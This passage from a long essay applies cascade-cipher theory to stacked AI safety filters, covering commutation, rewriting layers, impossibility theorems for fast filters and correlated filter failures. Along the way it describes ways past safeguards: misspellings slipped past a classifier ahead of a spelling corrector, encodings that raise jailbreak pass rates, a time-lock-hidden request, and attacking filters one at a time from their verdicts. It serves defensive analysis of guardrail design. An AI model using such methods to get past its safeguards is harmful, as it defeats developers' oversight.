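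Their proof contained several errors. Gaži and Maurer, in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, repaired it and showed that five passes with DES-sized keys and blocks are secure up to about 2⁸³ queries. These figures were lower limits, and the best known attack on triple encryption took about 2⁹⁰. Dai and Steinberger (2014), in *Tight security bounds for multiple encryption*, closed the gap for chains of any length by improving both the proofs and the attacks. For a key of *κ* bits, a block of *n* bits and *ℓ* passes, they found that the security is about 2 to the power

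*κ* + min{ *κ*(*ℓ*′ − 2)/2, *n*(*ℓ*′ − 2)/*ℓ*′ },

where *ℓ*′ is the number of passes rounded up to an even number. For the sizes used in DES, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Total key bits | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | about 2⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 112 | about 2⁵⁶ |
| 3 | 168 | about 2⁸⁸ |
| 4 | 224 | about 2⁸⁸ |
| 5 | 280 | about 2⁹⁹ |

Every other pass adds almost nothing, and the rest add less and less. The figure never exceeds 2¹²⁰, the number of possible key-block pairs, however long the chain is.

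All these results are about one ideal cipher repeated with fresh keys. They do not cover attacks that exploit the structure of a real cipher, such as differential and linear cryptanalysis, or measure any benefit from combining different kinds of cipher.

### Making weak ciphers stronger

Maurer and Tessaro, in *Computational Indistinguishability Amplification*, dropped the assumption of an ideal cipher. They started from ciphers that may be weak, and assumed only that no attacker with reasonable computing power gains an advantage of more than *δ* against any one of them. For a cascade of *m* such ciphers with independent keys, they proved that the advantage is at most

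2ᵐ⁻¹ × *δ*ᵐ,

plus a small error term. Three ciphers with *δ* = 0.1 give a chain with 0.004. Three ciphers with *δ* = 0.6 give a bound of 0.864, which is worse than the bound for one cipher alone. The chain improves on its members only if *δ* is below one half.

The factor 2ᵐ⁻¹ comes from the way errors combine, as in the simpler case of adding two biased random bits. Suppose one bit is 0 with probability 60% and another with probability 70%, which are 0.1 and 0.2 above an even chance. Their sum, with 1 + 1 = 0, is 0 with probability 54%, and the remaining bias of 0.04 is twice the product of 0.1 and 0.2. Maurer and Tessaro found that cascades can avoid this factor with little extra computation if the sender adds a secret random value to each block before the first cipher and another after the last. The bound for three ciphers with *δ* = 0.6 then falls to 0.6³, or 0.216, and any *δ* below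 1 is good enough if the chain is long enough.

The guarantee covers only attackers with somewhat less computing time than the individual ciphers can withstand, and the gap grows as the designer asks for a smaller error term. It also counts a cipher as strong only if its results look random for every message an attacker might choose. The cipher C₂ in the four-letter example fails this test because it always turns C into A. A cipher that passes can go anywhere in the chain, because a cascade with one truly random permutation in it is itself a truly random permutation. A cipher that is strong only on ordinary messages is safe only in first place.

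### Attackers who can reach the inner rounds

All of these proofs assume that the attacker can see the chain's inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between. *On the Round Security of Symmetric-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (Ramzan and Reyzin, 2000) examines how much security is left if the attacker can also feed chosen values into individual rounds and see the results.

They studied a four-round design by Luby and Rackoff. It splits a block into halves *L* and *R* and changes one half at a time, using four functions with secret keys. Writing ⊕ for addition bit by bit, the rounds are

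*S* = *L* ⊕ *h*₁(*R*)
*T* = *R* ⊕ *f*₁(*S*)
*V* = *S* ⊕ *f*₂(*T*)
*W* = *T* ⊕ *h*₂(*V*),

and the enciphered block consists of *V* and *W*. Luby and Rackoff had proved that the cipher is secure if an attacker cannot tell the four functions from random ones.

Ramzan and Reyzin proved that the four-round cipher remains secure even if the attacker can query both middle functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, as often as an efficient attack allows. It is no longer secure if the attacker has access to the first or last round. For example, an attacker who can compute *h*₁ can cancel the first round and attack the remaining three with a method that Luby and Rackoff knew. Nine queries are enough to distinguish the cipher from a random permutation almost every time.

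The outer two rounds therefore need secrecy but only a weak kind of randomness, while the middle two can be public but must be strongly random. Shannon suggested the same layout, with a public mix between two simple keyed ciphers. Even and Mansour's cipher is simpler still. It adds one secret key to the block, applies a public random permutation and adds a second secret key. Ramzan and Reyzin noted that their own techniques also prove this cipher secure.

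These proofs require the public part to behave like a random function. It is uncertain whether a designer can replace it with a real, fully public function without losing security. The result also applies to only one design, so it does not show that exposing inner layers is harmless in general. This limit matters for any filter that an attacker can test separately.

### Combining schemes in case one fails

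Cryptographers have generalised the idea behind Maurer and Massey's advice. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (*k*, *n*)-robust combiner as a construction that turns *n* candidate schemes for a task into one that is secure if at least *k* of the candidates are. The most useful kind takes two candidates and needs only one to be secure.

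Some combiners are simple. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given two candidates *f* and *g*, a designer can take two independent inputs *x* and *y* and output *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) side by side. Reversing the combination requires reversing both. For random number generators, adding the outputs is enough.

Herzberg (2002), in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, proved that a cascade of encryption schemes works as a combiner against attackers who can have messages of their choice encrypted. It does not protect against attackers who, after seeing the ciphertext they want to read, can still request decryptions of any other ciphertext. If the outer scheme is broken, such an attacker may be able to alter the outer layer without changing the message inside, then request the decryption of the altered ciphertext.

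Combining candidates is harder for some other tasks, such as oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two secrets from a sender. The sender must not learn which one, and the receiver must not learn the other. Harnik and colleagues proved that no combiner of the usual kind can build a secure protocol from two candidates when only one is good. They found an efficient combiner for three candidates when two are good. A bad candidate can leak either party's private information, so the combiner has the difficult task of protecting two parties with opposite interests.

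### Two hash functions side by side

A combiner protects against the failure of a component, but it may add no strength when every component is sound. The best-known example is hash functions, which compress a message of any length into a short fingerprint. A good hash function makes it hard to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. For a fingerprint of *n* bits, trying about 2ⁿᐟ² random messages is normally enough to find one, so a collision in a 160-bit hash function takes at most about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find.

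For more security, designers sometimes computed two different hash functions and joined the outputs. Two 160-bit outputs make one of 320 bits, and finding a collision for an ideal 320-bit function takes about 2¹⁶⁰ work. In *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004), Joux showed that finding one for the combined function can take barely more than 2⁸⁰.

The attack relies on the fact that most hash functions of the time read a message block by block and updated an internal state after each one. An attacker starts from the initial state of the first function, *F*, and spends about 2⁸⁰ steps finding two different blocks that lead to the same next state. From that state, the attacker finds another such pair. Choosing either block from each pair gives four messages with the same fingerprint, for twice the work of a single collision. After 80 pairs, there are 2⁸⁰ messages that all collide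 under *F*.

The attacker then applies the second function, *G*, to those messages. Since 2⁸⁰ messages are enough to expect a collision in any 160-bit function, two of them will probably collide under *G* as well as under the first function. The total work is about 80 × 2⁸⁰, or roughly 2⁸⁶, so adding *G* multiplies the attacker's work by about 80 instead of the expected 2⁸⁰.

Making *G* as different from *F* as possible does not help, because Joux's attack works even if *G* is an ideal random function unrelated to *F*, provided that *F* processes its blocks in this way. Adding a third function of the same iterated kind again makes the attack only modestly harder. Hoch and Shamir extended the attack to a wider class of designs in *Breaking the ICE*. Joux advised designers to assume that the combination is only as secure as the better of its two functions. If someone breaks *F*, *G* still protects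 against collisions. Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak (2013) note that this protection became more attractive after analysts broke several trusted hash functions.

When the goal is instead to keep a message secret, the same combination can be as weak as its weaker part. Suppose someone publishes the message's two fingerprints, and an attacker knows the message comes from a fairly small set. If the attacker can reverse *F* on that set, they can recover the message from *F* alone, and *G* adds no protection. The one-way combiner above avoids this because its two functions receive independent inputs.

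Joux found one proposed design that escapes the collision attack. RIPEMD's designers had sketched a longer version of their hash function that runs two computations in parallel and swaps part of the internal states between them after each round. An attacker can't build up collisions in one computation while ignoring the other, because each depends on the other.

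## How far safety filters behave like ciphers

Alternating two idempotent ciphers can add strength only if they do not commute. Most safety filters commute because they admit or block a text without changing it. Layers that rewrite the text may not commute, so their position in the stack can matter.

### Veto layers as sets

Write *A* for the set of texts that one veto layer admits and *B* for the set that another admits. A text gets past both only if it belongs to both sets, so the stack admits the intersection, *A* ∩ *B*. Intersections follow two simple rules:

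*A* ∩ *B* = *B* ∩ *A*
*A* ∩ *A* = *A*.

Veto layers therefore commute and are idempotent, like the ciphers that Shannon's algebra reduces to a single round. Running *A*, *B*, *A*, *B* admits exactly the same texts as running *A*, *B*, so alternating the filters adds no protection. Either stack admits no more texts than its stricter filter does alone.

The same algebra covers checks on the response if the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. An output classifier then corresponds to the set of prompts whose answers it admits. Trained refusals and probes also correspond to sets of prompts. Running one guard model on both the prompt and the response does not count as repetition, because the two texts differ and the two checks may admit different prompts.

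The order of the filters can still change how many calls a stack makes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) replayed three language models' saved verdicts on whether an operation was authorised, moving on to the next model only if the previous one had approved. A given set of models approved the same operations in any order. When Qwen3.5-27B reviewed the approvals of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it removed 260 incorrect approvals and 8 correct ones. In the reverse order, the smaller model removed no incorrect approvals and 109 correct ones. In either order, the two models together were no safer than the larger model alone and rejected 109 more legitimate operations.

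### Checks that draw fresh randomness

Repeating a check does make the stack stricter if the check draws fresh randomness on every run. Suppose a guard model admits a particular harmful text 20% of the time, independently on each run. Two runs will both admit it only 4% of the time. Repetition also adds false refusals. A harmless text that passes one run 99% of the time passes two runs about 98% of the time.

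Attackers can also repeat an attempt. If each attempt has a 4% chance of getting past a randomised check, 60 attempts give a 91% chance of success, whereas a fixed check that blocks a text blocks it every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for robustness. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for stopping people from copying a classifier through its answers, fixes the random choices for each input, so asking again gives the same result. A safety check built this way again blocks a fixed set of texts, so running it twice gains nothing.

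A model's responses can vary even when it always picks the most likely next token. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts under this setting, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the choice can depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. So the set algebra is only a close approximation for any layer that depends on the model's response.

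### Rewriting layers

A rewriting layer is a map *r* that turns a text *x* into a text *r*(*x*). If check *A* comes before *r*, it admits *x* when *x* is in *A*. If the check comes after, it admits *x* when *r*(*x*) is in *A*. For example, if *A* blocks any text containing the word "virus" and *r* corrects spelling, these conditions can differ for a text that misspells "virus".

| Order | Text checked | Verdict | Text the model receives |
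|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, then corrector | "write a vrius" | Admit | "write a virus" |
| Corrector, then classifier | "write a virus" | Block | None |

Software engineers have long known this mistake. MITRE's *CWE-179*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a script that rejects folder names containing two consecutive dots, which could lead out of the user's own folder. The script then deletes every tilde. A name with a tilde between two dots passes the check, then becomes the forbidden sequence when the tilde is deleted. MITRE's *CWE-180* advises developers to convert an input to its final form before checking it.

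Deletion can create the text it is meant to remove. Deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat", so deletion is not idempotent and may need more than one pass. MITRE's *CWE-182* lists several real products with this flaw.

Because the order of checks and rewriting can matter, alternating them can help. A stack that runs *A*, *r*, *A* admits a text only if both its original and its rewritten form pass, which would have stopped the misspelt request. But if *r* is idempotent, a second rewrite leaves the text unchanged, so a third check examines a text that has already passed. The stack therefore gains nothing after its second check, unlike AES, which keeps getting harder to attack over many rounds.

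*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on models that accept images as well as text. The system decoded disguised requests and screened both the original and the decoded form. In all 22 combinations tested, blocking a request if either form looked harmful stopped every attack that screening the decoded form alone stopped, while blocking only if both looked harmful stopped none that it missed. Blocking if either form looked harmful improved safety but also caused more false refusals, much as lowering a threshold does.

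Two different rewriting layers may also fail to commute with each other. Luo and Han found that the same two prompt modifications cut attack success by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. Repeating such a pair could therefore have an effect that a single pass does not, but non-commutativity does not guarantee that the effect is an improvement.

### Which layers a rewrite can weaken

A rewriting layer can weaken the checks before it, but under one condition it cannot weaken anything behind it. Let *T* stand for everything behind *r*: later checks, the model with its trained refusals, and checks on the response. Suppose an attacker finds a text *x* that gets a harmful answer from *r* followed by *T*. Then *T* received *r*(*x*) and failed to stop it. Someone facing *T* alone could run *r* on *x* and submit the result, with the same success:

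if *x* defeats *r* → *T*, then *r*(*x*) defeats *T*.

If 1,000 attempts are enough to defeat *r* followed by *T*, then 1,000 attempts and 1,000 runs of *r* are enough to defeat *T* alone. Adding *r* in front therefore cannot make *T* easier to break, as long as the attacker can run *r* with little compute and could submit *r*(*x*) directly to *T*. The proof also covers random rewriting, because the attacker can make the random choices too. It applies to a layer that sends several altered copies to the model and takes a majority vote as well, because if the harmful answer wins, at least one altered copy must have worked by itself.

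This result is about how hard it is to find an attack, so it doesn't rule out a higher success rate on a fixed list of attacks. For example, a model might misunderstand a badly misspelt request that it would answer if a spelling corrector repaired it first. An adaptive attacker gains nothing from that repair, because they could have spelt the request correctly themselves.

The checks before *r* have no such protection. Suppose *A* blocks every text that could defeat *T*, so that *A* followed by *T* is unbreakable. If a developer inserts the rewriting layer *r* between them, an attacker can break the stack with any text that *A* admits and *r* turns into one that defeats *T*, as with the corrector in the table. Putting *r* first keeps the stack at least as hard to break as *A* followed by *T*, while putting it between the two guarantees only that the stack is at least as hard to break as *T*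 alone.

Developers often put the checks first anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack checks the raw prompt before any layer changes what the model receives, starting with the checks that need the least compute. They warn that putting the same components in a different order makes a different system. A developer can keep these early checks and still have the guarantee by running the important ones again after the last layer that changes the input.

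Order also matters if someone can overrule a veto, a possibility the set model leaves out. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run simulated control rooms, applies up to ten safeguards in a fixed order. A lock against suppressing certain alarms comes after an AI adviser, so the lock still blocks a forbidden action if someone overrides the adviser's veto.

### Why the proof fails for a system prompt

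A system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which the model receives along with the user's text. Luo and Han count safety instructions in the system prompt as input modification. The proof doesn't apply to them, because the attacker cannot submit *r*(*x*). A user can type the same words, but the model receives them as part of the user's message, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight.

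The argument above cannot rule out that system prompts make models less safe, but this doesn't show that they do. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that work in shared communities, shows that an added instruction can have mixed effects. It gave two agent systems built on the same model an identical first-turn instruction to protect private content. Over 208 scenarios, the violation rate fell from 83% to 59% in one system and stayed at 96% in the other. Sometimes the instruction stopped the agent from writing to a shared document but led it to write a refusal that repeated protected details.

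The proof also doesn't cover changes made inside the model. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, built models in which a developer can switch off different abilities for different users. If restrictions behaved like sets, applying two would suppress everything that either suppresses alone. The combination typically did suppress more, but the assumption needed to prove this failed in some cases. Restrictions that were harmless separately could also damage the model's fluency when combined.

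### The first cipher and the last filter

Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, while the guarantee for filters covers whatever comes after the rewriting layer. Both results hold because a layer that the attacker can imitate cannot help them against the layer beyond it. The guarantees cover different layers because the attackers start from opposite ends. Someone who intercepts a ciphertext is at the end of the chain and can imitate the later ciphers by making up keys for them, whereas someone who writes a prompt is at the start of the stack and can imitate the layers in front.

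Both proofs fail when the attacker can't imitate the layer. This happens in a chain of ciphers when the keys are related, because the attacker can't generate the second key without knowing the first. A system prompt causes the same problem in a stack of filters.

For both ciphers and safety filters, layers that commute are guaranteed to be at least as strong together as the strongest one alone. If the layers are also idempotent, repeating them adds no strength.

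### What filters lack

Filters have no secret key. A developer can hide a classifier's weights and thresholds, but these are part of the design, which Kerckhoffs's rule assumes the attacker will learn. They are also usually the same for every user, so a jailbreak that works for one person normally works for others until the developer changes something, whereas finding one sender's key does not expose anyone else's messages. The cascade theorems also depend on the sender drawing keys independently. Developers cannot make two guard models independent by drawing random numbers, and models trained on similar examples may well miss the same attacks.

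A cipher must also be reversible by anyone who has the key, whereas rewriting a prompt loses information. A paraphraser may turn many differently worded prompts into the same sentence, which is how it can remove a disguise. Adding another rewriting layer cannot increase the number of different texts that reach the model. Nobody reverses the rewriting before the model reads the prompt, so a layer that scrambled requests as thoroughly as AES does would make the model useless to everybody.

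Finally, the attacker needs one working input instead of a key, and any text that passes every layer and gets a harmful answer is enough. There may be a great many such texts, and the attacker can tell immediately whether one has worked by reading the answer. Adding a cipher normally multiplies the number of keys to search, but adding a blocking filter only removes some of the texts that work. The filter also blocks some legitimate requests, whereas the intended receiver of a message sent through a chain of ciphers can always recover it.

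### Filters that compute less than the model

Cryptography also sets limits on what filters can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models cannot be protected by any input filter that computes much less than they do. Their theorem starts with any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, *G*. If a kind of puzzle called a time-lock puzzle exists, then there is a model *M*′ and a source of adversarial prompts, *G*′, such that:

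1. prompts from *G*′ get harmful answers from *M*′;
2. *M*′ behaves normally on almost all prompts from *G*;
3. no input filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can tell the two kinds of prompt apart appreciably better than by guessing.

A fast filter therefore has to admit the attacks or turn away innocent users as well.

Time-lock puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve. In a tiny version, the maker picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, with a starting number, 2. The solver must square the number ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker can take a shortcut by using the secret primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. When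 the primes are too large to find, cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another and that extra computers don't help much. Decades of experience support this, but it has not been proved.

In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful request. The puzzle looks like random numbers, which a text generator uses to choose its words. *G*′ uses the puzzle in place of those numbers, so the prompt it writes reads like an ordinary one. *M*′ recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

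The theorem applies only when the filter uses far less computation than the model, so it doesn't cover a filter that uses half as much. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), it covers filters that take fewer than about *t*ᵉ steps, where *t* is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and *e* is some constant between 0 and 1. If *e* were one half and *t* a million, the limit would be about a thousand steps.

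Most filters nevertheless use little compute. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might protect. They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would defeat its own purpose, because the developer could use the filter as the model and would then have to make sure it was safe. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) adds that filters have to decide quickly and so cannot follow long chains of reasoning.

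A stack of fast input filters is itself an input filter, and its running time is the sum of theirs. If the limit is a thousand steps, ten filters of fifty steps each take only five hundred. The theorem therefore applies to the whole stack, however different the filters are and whatever order they run in.

Filters that edit the prompt can have the same problem. Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem for them, assuming that a model can carry a hidden watermark that survives a given class of edits. They define the class so that several permitted edits in a row amount to another permitted edit, so alternating such rewriting layers gains nothing. This theorem requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, which makes it less relevant to ordinary jailbreaks.

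### What the theorem leaves open

The main objection is that nobody has a reason to build *M*′. The 2025 version concedes that its behaviour may be contrived, but replies that a seemingly artificial flaw in Ethereum smart contracts led to a theft of over $60 million in 2016. The conference version argues that an outside body such as a regulator needs filters that work for every model, so one bad model refutes a general guarantee. That is a good argument about regulators, but a developer guarding one known model needs a filter only for that model, and the theorem does not show that none exists. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* therefore overstates the result by concluding that any filter-based system can be bypassed.

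Existing models do resemble *M*′ in one way, since they can follow instructions that filters that use little compute struggle to interpret. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, the guard model Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts as written, and between 66% and 88% after the researchers applied simple encodings. This supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the guard model's input also contained the decoded request, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain the rise.

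The theorem does not cover trained refusals. After unlocking the request, *M*′ answers as an ordinary unsafe model would. If that underlying model refused the plain request, *M*′ would refuse it too.

An output classifier can also stop the attack if *M*′ answers in plain words and the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, including those that compute more than the model, but it applies where the harm is hard to judge. In their construction, the harm becomes apparent only after a computation that is too long for the filter but that someone with more time could carry out later.

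Probes are outside both theorems because they read the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the same distinction on practical grounds, arguing that external guard models miss what happens inside the model. The model could unlock a hidden request during its own computation. Probes could then detect the request where external filters that use little compute could not, but detection isn't guaranteed.

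Unlimited computing power would not make a filter perfect either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, except in trivial cases, no guardrail program can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all others. A stack of guardrails is also a program, so the same limit applies to it. The result does not rule out a stack that makes very few mistakes on the requests people actually send.

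## The arithmetic of layered filters

The number of attacks a stack lets through depends on how often each layer fails and how often the layers fail on the same text.

### When two filters miss the same attack

Suppose two veto layers examine the same prompts. The first misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and the second a share *p*₂. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

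where *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the filters tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds however the filters work.

With miss rates of 5% and 10%, the first term is 0.5% and the square root is about 6.5%.

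| Correlation | Attacks both filters miss | Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 100% |

The joint rate never exceeds 5%, because the stack stops everything the better filter stops. This limit also keeps the correlation below 1 unless the two miss rates are equal, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. Here the maximum correlation is 0.69, so 0.5 is closer to the worst case than it may seem. At 0.5, adding the second filter removes a quarter of the better filter's misses, compared with nine-tenths if the misses were independent.

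The formula applies only when both filters receive the same text. It does not cover a layer that is given a rewritten prompt or an experiment in which the attacker writes a separate prompt for each filter.

With three filters, the correlations between every pair do not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose attacks come in four equally common kinds. One filter misses kinds 1 and 2, another misses 1 and 3, and the last misses 1 and 4. Every pair is independent, yet all three miss kind 1, a quarter of all attacks. If the last filter misses kinds 2 and 3 instead, every pair is still independent, but no attack gets past all three. If the three filters were fully independent, they would all miss one attack in eight.

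### Why separately built checks fail together

Filters from different companies, with different code and training data, might seem likely to fail independently. Software engineers hoped for the same independence in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Some safety systems are more like a stack of filters, in which any layer can block a request. In a nuclear plant, for example, two programs may watch the reactor, and either can shut it down, so the system fails only if both miss the same emergency.

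Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not make failures independent. They imagined the population of all programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty of an input *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If a developer picks two programs independently at random, both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

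probability that both fail = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They do so in 26%, the average of 16% (0.4²) and 36% (0.6²), because the condition affects both coins even though neither coin affects the other.

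The gap is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, while the difficulty of the rest ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, 110 times higher. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is likely to fail too.

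Extra copies therefore help less than they would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model the designer needs seventeen.

The same reasoning applies to safety filters. Some harmful requests are hard for almost any filter to recognise, for example because a student could have sent the same words for a good reason. The model also treats inputs as arriving at random, but an attacker can look for the hard ones. On the hardest input in the 2001 example, two independently chosen programs both fail 49% of the time.

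### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

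Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Shared teaching does not explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. In one of these faults, programs checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is zero. The angle can also be 180 degrees, which more than one student forgot. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

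Knight and Leveson's experiment started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, which had found few identical faults.

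In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies with published failure rates. They added that the study of six programs had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, because their critics had no data showing independent failures.

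Redundancy can still help when failures are not independent, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. Their counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on 13. If failures were independent, a pair would be expected to fail together on about 0.4. The pair was therefore about 50 times more reliable than a single program, but about 35 times less reliable than independence would suggest.

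The six programs that never failed did better than the average pair. But all 27 had passed their 200 acceptance tests, so a developer could not have known which to choose. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against the risk that a single program turns out unusually unreliable. A developer who doesn't know which safety filter is strongest has a similar reason to use two.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Some programs from different agents or in different languages shared failures. Majority votes among three programs still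 cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two guard models trained to apply the same vague safety policy could fail together for the same reason.

### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that every team works in the same way, so that an input has a single difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the difficulty depend on the method. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, then

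probability that both fail = (mean of *θ*ᴬ) × (mean of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

For example, suppose that half of all attacks use odd spelling and half use a fictional story. Type A filters miss 2% of the odd-spelling attacks and 18% of the story attacks, and type B filters do the reverse, so every filter misses 10% overall. If misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past any two filters. On average, 1.64% get past two separately built filters of the same type, and 0.36% get past a pair with one filter of each type.

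Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming in advance that a real system has a negative covariance. They also warned that using different methods is not enough, because a pair that combines methods A and B can be worse than two separate products of method A if B is much weaker.

The idea has more support when people apply different checks to the same object, which is closer to what a stack of filters does. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from 63 students who looked for faults in two railway signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Each program contained eight planted faults. In the second program, one fault escaped 15% of the readers but 94% of the testers, while another escaped 78% of the readers but only 28% of the testers.

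From these individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs of students would miss:

| Pair of checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Mixing the methods worked best for both programs, and for the second the joint miss rate was lower than independence would predict. The advantage was modest, and the calculation assumed that two people looking for the same fault succeed or fail independently. The faults also didn't change in response to the methods. An attacker would look for jailbreaks that both filters tend to miss, so a low average joint miss rate is less reassuring for safety filters than for railway software.

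### How many tries an attacker needs

Suppose three filters each admit 1% of an attacker's tries, and the attacker learns only whether a try passed all three. If the filters fail independently, 0.01³ of tries, or one in a million, pass all three, so the attacker needs about a million tries on average.

If the attacker can see each filter's verdict and can satisfy one filter without disturbing the others, about 100 tries are enough for each filter, or 300 for all three. Similarly, a thief can set a lock's three 100-number dials one at a time if each dial clicks at the right number. The meet-in-the-middle attack on double encryption also turns a product into a sum by working on the parts separately.

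The arithmetic depends on whether partial progress survives a failure. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with two watchmakers who assemble watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of an interruption at each step. One has to restart the watch after every interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

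The figure of a million tries assumes that the filters fail independently. Suppose that 2% of an attacker's tries are hard to detect, and that each filter misses half of these and catches everything else. Each filter still admits 1% of tries, but all three admit 0.02 × 0.5³, or 0.25%. The attacker then needs about 400 tries instead of a million, even though the correlation between any two filters is only about 0.5 and the attacker sees no individual verdicts. The million-try figure also assumes blind guessing, so an attacker who starts from a jailbreak that worked on a similar model may need far fewer tries.

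The estimate of 300 tries does not hold if satisfying one filter undoes the attacker's progress against another. For example, odd spelling might hide a request's meaning from a guard model but make the text so improbable that a likelihood filter blocks it. In the extreme case, every change to the prompt re-randomizes all three verdicts, and an attacker who sees every verdict still needs a million tries. Shannon wanted confusion to have this effect in ciphers by forcing an attacker to solve for all parts of the key together.

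Safety filters do not automatically have this property. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

### Hiding which layer refused

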